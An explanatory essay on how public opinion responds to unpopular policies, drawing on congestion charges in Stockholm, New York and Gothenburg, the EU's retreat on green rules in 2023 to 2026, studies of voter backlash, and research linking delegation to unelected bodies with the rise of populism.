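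The thermostatic model fits part of this history. Support fell between 2004 and 2005, when drivers had paid nothing and knew of the charge only from the news. Under the model, the start of the charge should have reduced demand further. Instead support rose by 19 points, so people's preferred level of policy must have risen by more than the policy did. In 2016 the city raised the peak charge by 75% and extended it to the existing western bypass, and support dropped from 73% to 60%, as the model predicts. The press had barely covered the change, but drivers could see it on their bills.

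### New York's toll

In 2019, New York's legislature approved a toll on driving into Manhattan south of 60th Street. In June 2024, weeks before it was due to start at $15 for most cars, Governor Kathy Hochul suspended it. After that November's election she revived it at $9, and it began on 5 January 2025. Trotter (2026), in *How Kathy Hochul Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Congestion Pricing*, says Hochul paused the toll because Trump had made it controversial, and became its most visible champion when he attacked it again.

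The predictions of harm, such as Trump's claim that businesses would flee, did not come true. After 600 days of tolling, Kessler (2026) wrote in *A Congestion Pricing Victory Lap* that traffic in the zone was 11% faster, there were fewer collisions, and emergency vehicles were arriving up to a minute sooner. Traffic outside the zone had also sped up.

Opinion moved in the toll's favour, though by how much depends on the poll. In April 2024, a Siena College poll found 63% of New York State voters against the plan and 25% for it. By the spring after the launch, Siena's polls put opposition at around 40%. But a Quinnipiac University poll in March 2025 still found 54% of New York City voters against the toll and 41% for it. Kessler, whose organisation backs the toll, writes that polling "flipped" almost immediately, which overstates the change in the first few months.

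New York is also weaker evidence than Stockholm that experience changes minds. In February 2025 the Trump administration tried to cancel federal approval for the toll, and a federal judge blocked the attempt that May. In a city where most voters are Democrats, Trump's attack could have raised support for the toll on its own. Experience and party loyalty both pushed support up, so their effects can't be separated in the polls.

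The toll was still running in autumn 2026. In October Hochul spent a day promoting the transit projects it pays for, including an elevator at Bryant Park station (Meyer 2026, *Friday's Headlines*). Opposition persists in the suburbs, where the Republican congressman Mike Lawler was still complaining about the toll that month (Komanoff 2026, *Rep. Lawler Calls Congestion Pricing 'A Cash Grab'*). Hochul won re-election in November, and Colon (2026) reports in *Election Recap* that opponents of the toll lost races to Democrats. Democrats did well across the country that year, so those results are weak evidence of how voters saw the toll. If drivers respond as they did in Stockholm, the toll will face a harder test when it rises to $12 in 2028 and $15 in 2031.

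### Gothenburg, where support did not last

Stockholm's success encouraged Gothenburg, Sweden's second city, to adopt a congestion charge in January 2013. Börjesson and Kristoffersson (2014), in *The Gothenburg congestion charge*, found that many drivers adapted much as they had in Stockholm. Public opinion also followed Stockholm's pattern at first. Support fell to 27% just before the charge began and reached 51% in the autumn of 2014, according to Börjesson, in *Long-Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges*. But in a referendum that September, about 55% voted to abolish the charge. The council kept it because the revenue was already paying for a large package of transport projects. In January 2015 the council raised the peak charge by 22%, and support fell and continued to decline.

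Gothenburg had less to gain from a congestion charge than Stockholm. Its congestion was milder and occurred mostly around one motorway junction, so few drivers saw a difference. Public transport carried only about a quarter of peak trips across the boundary, compared with three-quarters in Stockholm, and many low-income commuters depended on their cars. The charge left most residents worse off. Much of the revenue went to a rail tunnel under the city whose benefits planners expected to be less than half its cost, and Börjesson thinks this made the charge look like just another tax.

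The official surveys in Gothenburg asked how people felt about the charge as part of financing the transport package, while Stockholm's asked how they would vote, so the levels of support are not comparable, but the direction is clear enough. Support in Gothenburg rose after the launch, which status quo bias could explain, but the gain disappeared after the price was raised and the result of a vote was ignored.

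### What favours acceptance

*Akzeptanz einer City-Maut vor und nach deren Einführung* (2022), a chart by the German think tank Agora Verkehrswende, compares support for city tolls before and after their introduction in five cities. Support rose by 11 points in both Oslo and Trondheim, 13 in Gothenburg, 19 in London and 22 in Stockholm, but it was still below half in Oslo, Trondheim and Gothenburg. The chart probably overstates how readily people accept tolls, because it includes only cities that introduced them.

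Quick, visible benefits seem to help mainly by setting how high support can go. Stockholm had more congestion to relieve than Gothenburg and ended up with more support, and people who believed in the benefits were always more supportive than those who did not. But support rose after the launch in every group, whatever its members believed. That rise probably depends more on the policy being less of a burden than people feared, which depends on whether they have a convenient alternative. Drivers in Stockholm could usually take the metro.

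The timing of the vote also matters. T&E's *Stockholm votes 'yes' to congestion charging*, an article by a European environmental group, contrasts the Stockholm referendum with one in Edinburgh, where voters clearly rejected a charge they had never experienced. Börjesson advises cities to hold a trial followed by a referendum, to avoid a vote just before the launch, and then to leave the price and design alone. A trial requires the city to pay for a system it may have to switch off, and Stockholm's cost about €200 million to set up.

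Policies against rare disasters have fewer of these advantages. People can't see an accident that a rule prevented the way a driver can see a shorter queue, whether the rule covers AI developers or nuclear plants. A trial of such a rule would therefore show people its costs and almost none of its benefits. If the rule works, the danger may also come to seem remote, so P* falls and the unchanged rule begins to look excessive. The best hope for acceptance is that the costs prove small and people get used to them.

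Eliasson also asks whether it is ethical to advise politicians to impose a policy against public opinion because voters will like it afterwards. Stockholm partly met this concern by holding a vote after a trial, so the public could have ended the charge after seeing its effects. Gothenburg's council also held a vote, but overruled the result. In the city's 2018 election, a new local party that opposed the rail tunnel won about 17% of the vote.

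## How parties and organised groups amplify opposition: European green policy in 2023 and 2024

In 2023, opponents of European green policy could turn to strong farm lobbies, mass-market newspapers and the largest group in the European Parliament, whereas the local party that punished Gothenburg's council had to start from nothing. Over the next three years the European Union withdrew, delayed or weakened many environmental rules, a reversal that journalists called the "greenlash".

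Most of these rules belonged to the European Green Deal, which Ursula von der Leyen launched when she became president of the European Commission in 2019, after a year of climate strikes. The Deal aims to cut the EU's greenhouse gas emissions to 55% below their 1990 level by 2030 and to reach climate neutrality by 2050. The Commission proposes EU laws, and the Parliament and the Council of national ministers must both approve them. This gives opponents several chances to stop a rule, usually with little public attention.

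A grievance usually goes through several stages before it changes a law. Some people bear a cost, or expect to. A lobby turns their complaints into a demand, and newspapers report the demand to people who bear no cost. A party then adopts it, hoping to win votes or divide a rival's supporters, and legislators change the rule because they agree or fear losing their seats. But a lobby or party that already dislikes a rule can also look for people with a grievance. The headlines look much the same in both cases, so much of the argument about the greenlash is about where it began.

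### Nature, pesticides and farm subsidies

In June 2022 the Commission proposed two laws on the same day. The Nature Restoration Law would require governments to start repairing damaged habitats on at least a fifth of the EU's land and sea by 2030. A pesticide regulation would halve the use and risk of chemical pesticides, also by 2030. Copa-Cogeca, the main European farm lobby, opposed both.

The European People's Party (EPP), the centre-right group to which von der Leyen's own Christian Democrats belong, joined the opposition in the spring of 2023. BBB's victory in the Dutch provincial elections that March had just shown its leaders that rural anger could lose them votes. In May the EPP walked out of talks on the nature law, and Emmanuel Macron called for a pause in new EU environmental rules. The EPP warned on social media that the law would turn Rovaniemi, a Finnish town that markets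 itself as the home of Santa Claus, into forest. Farmers had protested over nitrogen in the Netherlands and Belgium, but neither of the two proposals drew mass protests.

On 12 July 2023 a motion to reject the nature law failed by 312 votes to 324, partly because some EPP members defied their leaders. The motion would have passed if seven opponents had switched sides. Parliament approved a weaker final text in February 2024. The Council adopted it that June, after Austria's environment minister, Leonore Gewessler, defied her chancellor and cast a decisive vote in favour.

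Legislators had all but defeated the pesticide regulation before the largest farmers' protests began. The Parliament voted it down in November 2023, by 299 to 207. Von der Leyen announced its withdrawal on 6 February 2024, while tractors were blocking roads across Europe, so the withdrawal looked like a concession to the farmers.

Those protests had many causes. German farmers were defending their tax break on diesel, Polish farmers complained about cheap grain from Ukraine, and French farmers were angry about prices and paperwork as well as environmental rules. The EU responded mainly by loosening the environmental rules. One condition of its farm subsidies required larger arable farms to leave 4% of their land fallow or otherwise unproductive. In March 2024 the Commission proposed to drop this requirement and to exempt farms under 10 hectares from checks and penalties linked to the subsidy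 conditions. It skipped its usual impact assessment, and the changes became law in about ten weeks, just before the European election.

The farmers' road protests clearly hastened this change, but they had much less to do with the defeat of the pesticide regulation, which party and lobby opposition had brought about earlier.

### Germany's heating law

In February 2023 a draft German law leaked to newspapers. It would have required every heating system installed from January 2024 to run on at least 65% renewable energy. About three-quarters of German households heated with gas or oil, and the draft would in effect have banned new conventional boilers with ten months' notice. The tabloid *Bild* called it the "heating hammer". The liberal FDP was part of the governing coalition but attacked the bill. In July the Constitutional Court postponed the final vote after a Christian Democrat complained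 that members of parliament had too little time to study the text.

*The Electoral Impact of Housing Climate Policy* (Kistinger, Kögel and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching an average house to a heat pump, including any insulation or new radiators it needed, would typically cost between €20,000 and €53,000. A pump that performed well might save about €9,750 in running costs over 20 years.

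Parliament passed a milder law on 8 September. It allowed repairs to existing boilers, accepted more technologies and delayed the 65% rule until each municipality had drawn up a heating plan, due between 2026 and 2028. Subsidies would cover 30 to 70% of the cost of a new system, up to €21,000, but the government did not publish the revised subsidy scheme until 29 December. So when Bavaria and Hesse held state elections in October, homeowners had heard a great deal about the cost but could not yet know how much help they would get.

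### How affected voters reacted

Several studies have compared people who bore the costs of a green policy with similar people who did not. *Green backlash and right-wing populism* (Bosetti, Colantone and colleagues, 2025) reviews this research and finds a backlash among citizens whom climate policies hurt, which mainly benefits populist right-wing parties. Two of the best-designed studies are *The Political Consequences of Green Policies* (Colantone, Di Lonardo and colleagues, 2024), on a car ban in Milan, and *The Energy Transition and Support for the Radical Right* (Voeten, 2025), on a Dutch tax on household gas. Kistinger and colleagues studied the elections in Bavaria and Hesse.

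| Policy | Who bore the cost | Comparison group | Change in voting, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan's ban on older cars | Owners of banned diesel cars | Owners of similar cars that remained legal | +13.5 for Lega, a right-wing populist party |
| Dutch gas tax | Renters who paid their own energy bills | Renters with energy included in the rent | +5 to 6 for the radical right |
| German heating law | Municipalities with the most homes facing high costs | Less exposed municipalities | +2.4 for the far right, +6.5 for the conservatives, −2.9 for the federal governing parties |

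In July 2018, Milan announced a weekday ban on the most polluting vehicles in Area B, a zone where 97% of the city's residents live. The ban covered diesel cars built to the Euro 4 emissions standard, but not petrol cars of the same age or newer diesels. Affected owners reported a median loss of €3,750, about 17% of a typical resident's yearly income.

Diesel owners may differ from petrol owners in their politics, so Colantone and colleagues compared the gap in Lega voting between the two groups among owners of older cars with the gap among owners of newer cars. Suppose, with invented figures, that owners of newer diesels are 5 points less likely to vote for Lega than owners of newer petrol cars. Without the ban, one would expect about the same gap among owners of older cars. If older-diesel owners are instead 8 points more likely to vote for Lega, the ban accounts for 13 points. The actual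 figure, based on a survey of 1,073 car owners, is 13.5 points, the average of six estimates that range from 9 to 18. About 24% of the sample voted for Lega in the 2019 European election, so even a 9-point effect is large. Older-diesel owners had not been drifting towards Lega before the ban.

The drivers who switched to Lega had not turned against environmentalism. They were as likely as other drivers to support climate neutrality by 2050, and somewhat more interested in donating to a local campaign against smog. But they were 36 percentage points more likely to say that governments and big firms, more than citizens, were responsible for protecting the environment. They objected to paying for cleaner air for everyone else. Nearly half of Lega's new voters came from small parties and only 3% from the mayor's Democratic Party, which lost no measurable support.

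Milan offered owners of banned vehicles money towards a replacement or public transport, and those who received it were no more likely to switch to Lega than drivers unaffected by the ban. That suggests compensation reduces backlash, but drivers had to apply for it, and those who did may have been less angry to begin with. Some may also have received the money only after the election.

The Dutch government taxed household gas and spent the revenue on renewable energy subsidies. Voeten followed the same people from 2007 to 2020 and found that they shifted their support to the radical right without adopting the opinions that usually go with it. Their views on immigration and the EU did not change, nor did where they placed themselves between left and right.

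For Germany, Kistinger and colleagues used census maps of the housing stock to estimate how many people in each municipality would face high costs. They compared the change in votes in Bavaria and Hesse with the change in Lower Saxony, which had voted in October 2022, before the leak. The gains for the conservatives and the far right remained when the researchers changed the method. The energy crisis of 2022 had also hit old, badly insulated houses hardest, so the comparison may not remove all of its effects from the figures.

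All three studies compare people who paid more with people who paid less. If *Bild* and the FDP turned every German against the heating law by the same amount, the comparison would not show it. The studies also don't establish whether the policies lost votes overall. Colantone and colleagues point out that Milan's Democrats may have gained votes from residents who liked the ban.

### Opposition organised from above

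The best-known case against mass backlash comes from research on gay rights in the United States, where advocates had long heard that pressing too hard would turn the public against them. In *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes*, Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2015) defined opinion backlash as a large, negative and enduring shift in opinion against a group or policy, in response to an event that threatens the status quo. They showed randomly chosen groups of Americans an invented news story about a court extending gay rights in Oregon, the state legislature doing so, or a gay pride parade, while a control group read about gun policy. All the participants then reported how warmly they felt towards gay people, whether they supported same-sex marriage and how much the issue mattered to them.

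The second test used a real event, the Supreme Court's two rulings in favour of same-sex couples on 26 June 2013. UCI News' *Political science study co-authored by UCI debunks idea of public opinion backlash* reports that the team surveyed more than 2,400 people in early June and a new sample in the days after the rulings. Neither the invented stories nor the rulings produced a backlash, even among groups already inclined to dislike gay people.

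Yet gay rights had met fierce opposition. In *Elite Mobilization*, Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2020) argue that leaders of conservative organisations, wealthy donors and activist pastors produced much of it by mobilising people who already disagreed. They tested this on a case the press had treated as a classic popular revolt. Iowa's Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage in April 2009, and in November 2010 voters removed three of its judges, the first to lose a retention vote in the 48 years Iowa had held them.

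Bob Vander Plaats launched the campaign against the judges in August 2010, 16 months after the ruling, having lost the Republican primary for governor. Six contributions supplied $990,851, only 1% of it from within Iowa. In Illinois that year, opponents of a judge in a dispute over compensation lawsuits raised $636,210 in 27 contributions, 72% of it from within the state. Iowa's campaigners also had to remind supporters to turn over the ballot paper, because the judges' names were on the back.

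The funding shows who organised the campaign, but removing the judges still took a majority of those voting on them. Only about 27% of Iowans had agreed with the ruling, so the campaign could win by getting people who already disagreed to vote against the judges, without changing anyone's mind. The evidence also applies imperfectly to climate policy, because same-sex marriage costs its opponents no money, while a new boiler can cost a year's income.

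Parts of the European story fit the account. In *Going against the Grain*, Dickson and Hobolt analysed nearly half a million party press releases and argue that radical right parties increasingly use climate policy as a wedge issue to split their rivals' supporters. Dickson's work on Britain suggests how this strategy combines with hardship. Households exposed to rising energy prices moved towards the radical right while parties blamed the government's net-zero target for the increases. French drivers had similarly blamed the fuel tax for a price rise that came mostly from the oil market, but they did so without needing a party to prompt them.

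The press also shapes how outsiders see a protest. In a Dutch experiment, De Vries and her co-authors found that the same protest action won more public support when it opposed environmental policy than when it demanded more of it. This bias was strongest among right-leaning people with little education and low trust in science and politics, and the researchers link it to media coverage. The same tactic, such as a motorway blockade, can therefore help farmers but harm climate activists.

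### A stable majority

Survey evidence suggests that the public had not turned against green policy in general. *Debunking the Backlash* (Abou-Chadi, Jansen and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of about 15,000 people in Germany, France and Poland in late 2023, after the fight over Germany's heating law and as the farm protests were starting. Asked whether politicians should do more about climate change or had already gone too far, 57% in France, 53% in Germany and 51% in Poland wanted more. Opponents made up 23% in France and roughly 30% in Germany and Poland. Similar German surveys from 2021 and 2022 had found much the same pattern. Even among people planning to vote for Germany's Christian Democrats, more wanted further action than thought politicians had gone too far.

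Respondents also chose between pairs of policies drawn at random from a list of 40, with the option of doing nothing more as a baseline. They liked public investment in power grids and transport, and subsidies to help industry cut emissions, but disliked higher carbon prices on heating and transport. A ban on new cars with combustion engines was the least popular measure in all three countries. Limits on gas and oil heating were also very unpopular, especially in Germany and Poland.

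Abou-Chadi and colleagues conclude that the greenlash was largely overblown, and they advised parties not to weaken their ambitions before the election. Their figures on general support justify the first claim. The advice follows less directly, because the survey measured support, not how high a priority voters gave the issue or how strongly they felt about it. A voter who wants more climate policy but hates the car ban may well choose a party on the ban alone. Smith and co-authors (2025) surveyed 19,328 people in 13 EU countries and found that moderates whose support depends on the measure, whom they call *conditionals*, were common among voters of the centrist and centre-right parties.

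### Why both findings can be true

A reaction can be strong in one group and almost invisible nationally. If a rule imposes a heavy cost on 5% of the population and their support for climate policy falls by 30 points, national support drops by 1.5 points, too little for two polls of 5,000 people each to detect reliably. If the same people also become 13.5 points more likely to vote for an opposition party, as drivers affected by Milan's vehicle ban did, that party's national vote share rises by about 0.7 points. Milan's ban covered 118,259 vehicles. Even if each had a different owner who voted and reacted like the surveyed drivers, Lega would have gained about 16,000 votes in a city of 1.4 million people.

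Votes can shift without any fall in support for green policy. The Milanese drivers kept their green views but voted for Lega, so a poll on climate policy would have shown no drop in their support.

The two bodies of research also measure self-interest differently. Abou-Chadi and colleagues found no systematic link between opposition to climate policy and a person's income, job status or industry, and attributed the opposition mainly to ideology and party. But the cost of Milan's ban depended on which car someone owned, the Dutch tax fell on whoever paid the gas bill, and the German law would cost most in old houses. Kistinger and colleagues report that the carbon intensity of German homes hardly correlates with income. A survey can therefore find no difference between rich and poor even when there is a large difference between neighbours.

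Dilution cannot explain the backlash against the heating law, which threatened most German homeowners rather than a small minority. The better explanation is that a majority wanted more climate policy but disliked almost any version of it that affected their own homes. Opposition parties could therefore win votes over the boiler ban without persuading anyone that climate change was unimportant.

The evidence on direct costs is a better guide to who will switch votes than the research on elites, because it rests on real elections and careful comparisons. The research on elites better explains the timing and targets of opposition, such as why the European People's Party (EPP) fought a nature law that imposed no direct charge on most households.

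### From the 2024 election to the retreats of 2026

In the European election of June 2024 the Greens fell from about 70 seats to 53. They lost most heavily in Germany and France, while green-left parties came first in Denmark and the Netherlands. Parties to the right of the EPP took about a quarter of the seats. In the Parliament's post-election survey, voters said the cost of living and the economy had weighed most on their choice. Tingley (2025) warns against reading such results as judgments on green policy, and notes that inflation and immigration mattered far more than green policy to Donald Trump's re-election. He also cites research showing that opposition to wind farms is prominent in wealthy, liberal areas, a pattern that the focus on populist parties tends to hide.

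The election nevertheless changed what the Parliament could do to green laws. The EPP held 188 of the 720 seats and the three groups to its right held 187, for a total of 375, just above the 361 needed for a majority when everyone votes. In the previous Parliament, the EPP and the groups to its right had fallen well short of a majority. People who voted for the radical right because of immigration thus helped create a majority for weakening green laws, whether or not they cared about those laws. At national level, Lockwood and Lockwood's *How Do Right-Wing Populist Parties Influence Climate and Renewable Energy Policies* similarly found that right-wing populists in power had a large negative effect on climate policy in OECD countries between 2007 and 2018.

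In November 2025 the EPP used the new majority, including far-right votes, to weaken a law that makes large companies check their suppliers for environmental damage and labour abuses. *Omnibus to Nowhere*, a critical essay by Vauchez (2026), describes this as a breach of the long-standing barrier against the hard right. The vote was part of the Omnibus, a wider programme in which the Commission has been rewriting EU laws on subjects from chemicals to artificial intelligence in the name of competitiveness. Vauchez counts European industry, the big American technology platforms and the Trump administration among its backers. He argues that the programme promises businesses €37.5 billion in savings without a demonstrated link between deregulation and growth.

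In *立规易落地难，欧盟绿色政策接连“改口”*, the Chinese journalist Wu (2026) lists the EU's retreats on green policy. The EU removed about 80% of companies from its rules on sustainability reporting, delayed the supplier law to 2029 and twice postponed a ban on goods linked to deforestation. Negotiations on a law against misleading green advertising stopped. The carbon charge on imports now exempts about 90% of importers but still covers 99% of the emissions, so that change did little harm to the climate. In July 2026 the Commission's plan to loosen the EU's carbon market also drew criticism, according to Euronews' *EU criticised over major shakeup of its flagship emissions policy* (2026).

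Wu ranks industry's troubles first among the causes, especially high energy prices and competition from American subsidies, and also mentions disputes between member states and falling public support. For the rules on reporting and suppliers, business pressure is the more convincing explanation, because these rules never appeared on household bills and no crowds demanded their repeal. This was counter-mobilization by firms, and the earlier tractor protests gave it political cover. *Confronting Backlash Against Europe's Green Transition* (Jones and Youngs, 2025) likewise attributes the greenlash to an increasingly diverse set of actors.

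Weakening the car rules has a better claim to popular backing. The EU had decided that all new cars sold from 2035 must have zero emissions, which amounted to the ban that Abou-Chadi and colleagues found least popular of all 40 measures. In December 2025 the Commission proposed requiring a 90% cut instead. On 4 November 2026 the Parliament's environment committee voted for a cut of 87.5% from 2021 levels (Euronews, *MEPs back further weakening of 2035 car emissions targets*, 2026). The EPP Group presented the vote as a victory for Europe's car industry and the delivery of the group's own pledge. The manufacturers, the party and many of its voters all wanted weaker rules.

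## Keeping decisions away from voters as a cause of populism

The European Parliament can weaken the 2035 car rules because elected legislators still control them. Governments have handed many other decisions to central banks, courts, independent agencies and international bodies, and a new majority has much less power to change those. Political scientists call this depoliticization, and several of them blame it for part of the rise of populist parties in Europe since the 1990s. If they are right, a government that prevents voters from changing an unpopular rule may only delay a backlash and make voters angrier.

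The argument has three steps:

1. The main parties come to agree on large questions such as trade, immigration and European integration, and they hand many choices to experts, courts and international bodies.
2. Voters who dislike the results find that electing a different government does not change them.
3. New parties attack the arrangement itself as well as the policies, and promise to take power back from judges, officials and Brussels.

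In a lecture published in 2021, the political scientist Cas Mudde defines populism as the belief that society consists of a pure people and a corrupt elite, and that politics should express the people's general will. A voter who believes this will see little reason to let a court or a central bank overrule the majority.

### Four versions of the argument

In *Ruling the Void* (2013), the Irish political scientist Peter Mair argued that the main parties had lost their roots in society and that citizens had withdrawn from politics in response. An editor assembled the book from his drafts after he died in 2011. Tribune's *How the Centre Killed Democracy* (2024) notes that the book's details come mainly from Europe, especially the EU.

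In an earlier paper, *Representative versus responsible government* (2009), he explained why parties disappoint their voters. Parties are supposed to do what voters want, but also to govern prudently, which means honouring treaties, debts and the commitments of earlier governments. These obligations have grown, and parties no longer have the ties to society that once helped them persuade voters to accept the gap between what they wanted and what the government did.

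Mudde calls populism "an illiberal democratic response to undemocratic liberalism". He uses "undemocratic liberalism" to mean liberal policies that elected politicians adopted with little public debate. His main example is immigration, which most European parties kept out of election campaigns until populists raised it in the 1990s. Leaders also presented policy choices as inevitable. Tony Blair told his party in 2005 that people who wanted to debate globalisation "might as well debate whether autumn should follow summer".

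In *Will vs. Reason* (2017), the Swiss political scientist Daniele Caramani argues that populism and technocracy, or rule by experts, are rivals that both oppose party government. Both assume that society has a single general interest, which leaders can identify through expertise (for technocrats) or the will of the people (for populists), without parties bargaining on behalf of different groups.

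Christopher Bickerton and Carlo Invernizzi Accetti argue in *Technopopulism* (2021) that politicians increasingly claim both to speak for the whole people and to know what works, as Tony Blair and Emmanuel Macron did. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review*, they trace this to centrist parties that competed over who was most competent to govern and left room for challengers such as Italy's Five Star Movement and Spain's Podemos. On this view, populists need not campaign against experts.

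### Converging parties and lost voters

There is fairly good evidence that parties lose voters when they become alike. *What explains mainstream party decline across Europe?* (Spoon and Klüver, 2019) found that as the main parties in 16 European countries moved towards the centre, voters switched to more extreme parties on both the left and the right. *Why the left has more to lose from ideological convergence than the right* (Grant and Tilley, 2023) reports that voters who see the centre-left and centre-right as similar become less loyal to either, which makes room for radical challengers.

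Convergence between the main parties seems to matter most in bad economic times. Across more than 350 elections in 22 Western democracies, anti-system parties did best when the economy was shrinking and the main parties had moved closer together. Populism can also succeed without convergence. American parties had been moving apart for decades when Donald Trump won in 2016, although the leaders of both had supported the trade agreements he attacked.

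These results support the claim about parties but provide little evidence about delegation. Someone who thinks the main parties offer the same immigration policy has a reason to stop voting for them even if parliament makes every decision.

### Whether voters notice

Voters can resent losing a choice only if they know they have lost it. In *Democracy without Choice*, Ruiz-Rufino and Alonso studied this during the eurozone crisis, when lenders imposed budget conditions on the countries they rescued. They argue that a government's loss of autonomy affects people's satisfaction with democracy when people can see the outside constraint. A bailout agreement is hard to miss because ministers announce cuts and name the lenders who demanded them.

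In *The Democratic Regression*, Zürn and Schäfer (2023) blame populism on parliaments that respond less to disadvantaged citizens and on the growing role of unelected institutions. The order of events only partly fits this theory. In the United States, the share of people who thought politicians cared about their views fell from over 70% in 1958 to little more than 30% in 2004, but much of the transfer of power to unelected bodies came late in that period. Between 1990 and 2008, for instance, 84 countries passed laws to make their central banks more independent. Distrust of politicians therefore cannot simply be a result of delegation, and was probably one of its causes, because politicians could gain credibility by giving decisions to institutions that people trusted more.

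In 16 electoral democracies, populist parties tended to be stronger where unelected bodies had more power, but the correlation was only 0.23. Differences in the power of these bodies therefore account for roughly 5% of the variation in the populist vote (0.23 squared).

*How to understand the rise of authoritarian populism*, a 2024 blog post by Schäfer and Zürn on The Loop, argues that political causes matter more than single issues such as migration. People who feel they have no say are more likely to vote for populists. But populist leaders also regularly tell their supporters that the elite ignores them, so some of that feeling may come from following a populist party.

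### Italy under Monti and Draghi

Italy has tried government by experts more often than any other large European democracy. In November 2011, when the state was close to being unable to borrow at affordable rates, the economist Mario Monti formed a cabinet with no party politicians. The public responded favourably at first. *Technocracy, Trust and Democracy* (Merler, 2019) treated Monti's appointment as a natural experiment and found that satisfaction with democracy rose. *The most popular technocrat in Europe* (Wojewoda, 2012) reported that Monti still had a higher trust rating than elected politicians a year later.

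Monti raised the pension age and brought back a property tax on family homes, and unemployment rose from about 9% to about 12%. In the February 2013 election, his new coalition won around 10% of the vote. The Five Star Movement, led by the comedian Beppe Grillo, campaigned against both Monti's record and the established parties, and won 25% in its first general election.

These 15 months seem to fit the whole argument, but it is impossible to tell how much of the anger was about unelected ministers and how much about pensions, taxes and jobs. Later events fit *Technopopulism* better. In 2018 Five Star and the right-wing Lega formed a government and made Giuseppe Conte, a law professor who had never held elected office, prime minister. In 2021 both parties joined a cabinet under Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank.

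Vittori, Paulis and colleagues (2023), in *Do technocrats boost the acceptance of policy proposals among the citizenry?*, used Draghi's government for an experiment with 5,003 Italians. Each person rated five proposals from 0 to 10, including a higher wealth tax and stricter entry rules for asylum seekers. The text randomly named either one of Draghi's non-party ministers or a party leader as the proposer. Naming a non-party minister raised the average rating by 0.5 points. The gain was largest among people inclined to dislike the proposal. Those furthest to the left rated the right-wing proposals at least 1.5 points higher if they came from a non-party minister. The gain was no larger among people who distrusted parliament and parties than among those who trusted them.

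So experts can make an unwelcome policy easier to accept, at least when it is first proposed. But in the experiment the minister only planned to propose a law, and parliament would still have decided. The result is little guide to how Italians would respond to an expert body that could act without parliament's consent.

The radical right Brothers of Italy was the only sizeable party that stayed out of Draghi's coalition. At the next election, in 2022, its vote share rose from 4% to 26%. This fits the idea that a government of nearly every party leaves its critics with a single alternative. But polls had already put the party at around 17% when Draghi took office, and it took many of its voters from Lega.

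Appointing technocrats as ministers may also reduce turnout. In *The consequences of technocracy on electoral participation*, Angelucci, Emanuele and Improta (2025) examined 371 general elections in 20 Western European countries from 1945 to 2022. Turnout was 3.4 percentage points lower after a cabinet made up entirely of non-party ministers than after one with none. On average, such ministers held only 7% of posts, which by this estimate would lower turnout by about a quarter of a point. However, parties tend to appoint them in hard times, when voters may already be disillusioned. The estimate controls for economic growth and EU bailouts, but it cannot account for every reason people lose patience with parties.

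### Populism and delegation in different places

Countries that delegate the same powers have very different levels of populism, according to Mudde's own figures. Malta and Italy share a currency, a central bank and EU trade policy, yet populist parties won 0.4% of the vote in Malta and a majority in Italy. The EU bailed out five countries, and in three of them populist parties did no better in the first election after the crisis than in the last one before it. Mudde accepts that the effect may have come later, as in Spain.

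Switzerland presents the opposite difficulty, because populism is strong there even though few electorates have more power to overturn a decision. The country is outside the EU, and its citizens vote on national laws several times a year. The right-wing populist Swiss People's Party has been the largest party since 1999. In 2018 it asked voters to put the Swiss constitution above international law, under a slogan about foreign judges, and about two-thirds voted no. Many of the party's own supporters evidently cared more about its other policies.

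The UK Independence Party won nearly 13% of the vote in 2015. Britain then left the EU and took powers back, but the party's successor, Reform UK, still won 14% in 2024. Reform campaigned mainly on immigration, which had risen to record levels under rules that British ministers wrote.

Immigration is the strongest rival explanation. Elisabeth Ivarsflaten compared seven countries in *What Unites Right-Wing Populists in Western Europe?* (2008) and found that no populist right party had done well without mobilising grievances over immigration. Economic loss matters too. Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found in *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism* (2018) that nationalist and radical right parties gained more in European regions where Chinese imports had hit local industry harder.

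Defenders of the depoliticization argument reply that voters had reason to be angry about immigration and trade because the main parties had refused to compete over these issues. That is plausible, but it makes the argument much harder to test, because the main parties agreed on almost any policy that populists attack. If they had disagreed, voters could have turned to one of them instead.

### The case for delegation

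Governments have a good reason to delegate some decisions, because voters and investors may not believe their promises. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this problem in 1977. Suppose unemployment is normally 6% and the government wants it to be 4%. Each point of inflation above what people expect lowers unemployment by one point, because firms hire more before wages catch up. The government measures the harm by squaring the inflation rate and adding the square of the gap between actual unemployment and 4%.

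| Situation | Inflation | Unemployment | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government promises no inflation and keeps its word | 0% | 6% | 0 + 4 = 4 |
| People believe the promise and the government breaks it | 1% | 5% | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| People expect the government to break it | 2% | 6% | 4 + 4 = 8 |

Once people believe a government's promise of low inflation, the government does better by breaking it. People know this, so they build inflation into wages and prices. Expectations settle at 2%, the rate at which the government gains nothing by going higher or lower. The country then has inflation and no extra jobs, which is worse than if the government had been unable to break its promise. A central bank that ministers cannot instruct makes the promise believable. Markets seem to respond to people as well as institutions. Vittori and colleagues cite research showing that appointing technocrats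 reduces a government's borrowing costs.

Governments face a similar temptation with long-term risks. The cost of a dike or a pollution limit falls before the next election and most of the benefit comes after it, so each government gains by leaving the work to its successor. Dutch cabinets put off cutting nitrogen pollution for decades until a court stopped them.

The comparison with inflation has limits. Most people agree that inflation should be low, and the statistics office publishes the rate every month, so anyone can see whether the central bank is doing its job. But nobody can see from month to month whether an agency has made a rare disaster less likely. Deciding how much to give up now for safety later also depends on values, and experts have no special authority on those.

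### What voters resent losing

Mudde's two main examples are the EU's Banking Union and immigration. When EU governments created the Banking Union, which moved the supervision of large banks to the European level, they made some of the key decisions only months before the 2014 European election, yet hardly any party campaigned on it. He considers this a striking case of a decision kept from voters, but no revolt followed. Immigration, by contrast, became the central issue of the populist right. Banking policy was made no more openly than immigration policy, so the difference seems to be that people had strong views about immigration and could see its effects where they lived.

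Delegation therefore seems to provoke the most resentment when it takes away a choice that people already disagree about strongly, or when an outside body imposes a visible loss, as in the bailouts. Public health officials met the same reaction when their COVID-19 orders affected daily life. Few voters object to the wide powers of agencies that certify aircraft or inspect food, presumably because nearly everyone wants the same result. Non-party ministers who answer to parliament seem to cause little offence in themselves. Central banks also caused little resentment for a long time, but Schäfer and Zürn report that people have come to see them as less impartial.

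Mudde thinks more rule by experts is unlikely to defeat populism, since he believes such rule helped to create it. He wants politicians to argue openly for what they have done, but he does not conclude that governments must take back everything they have delegated.

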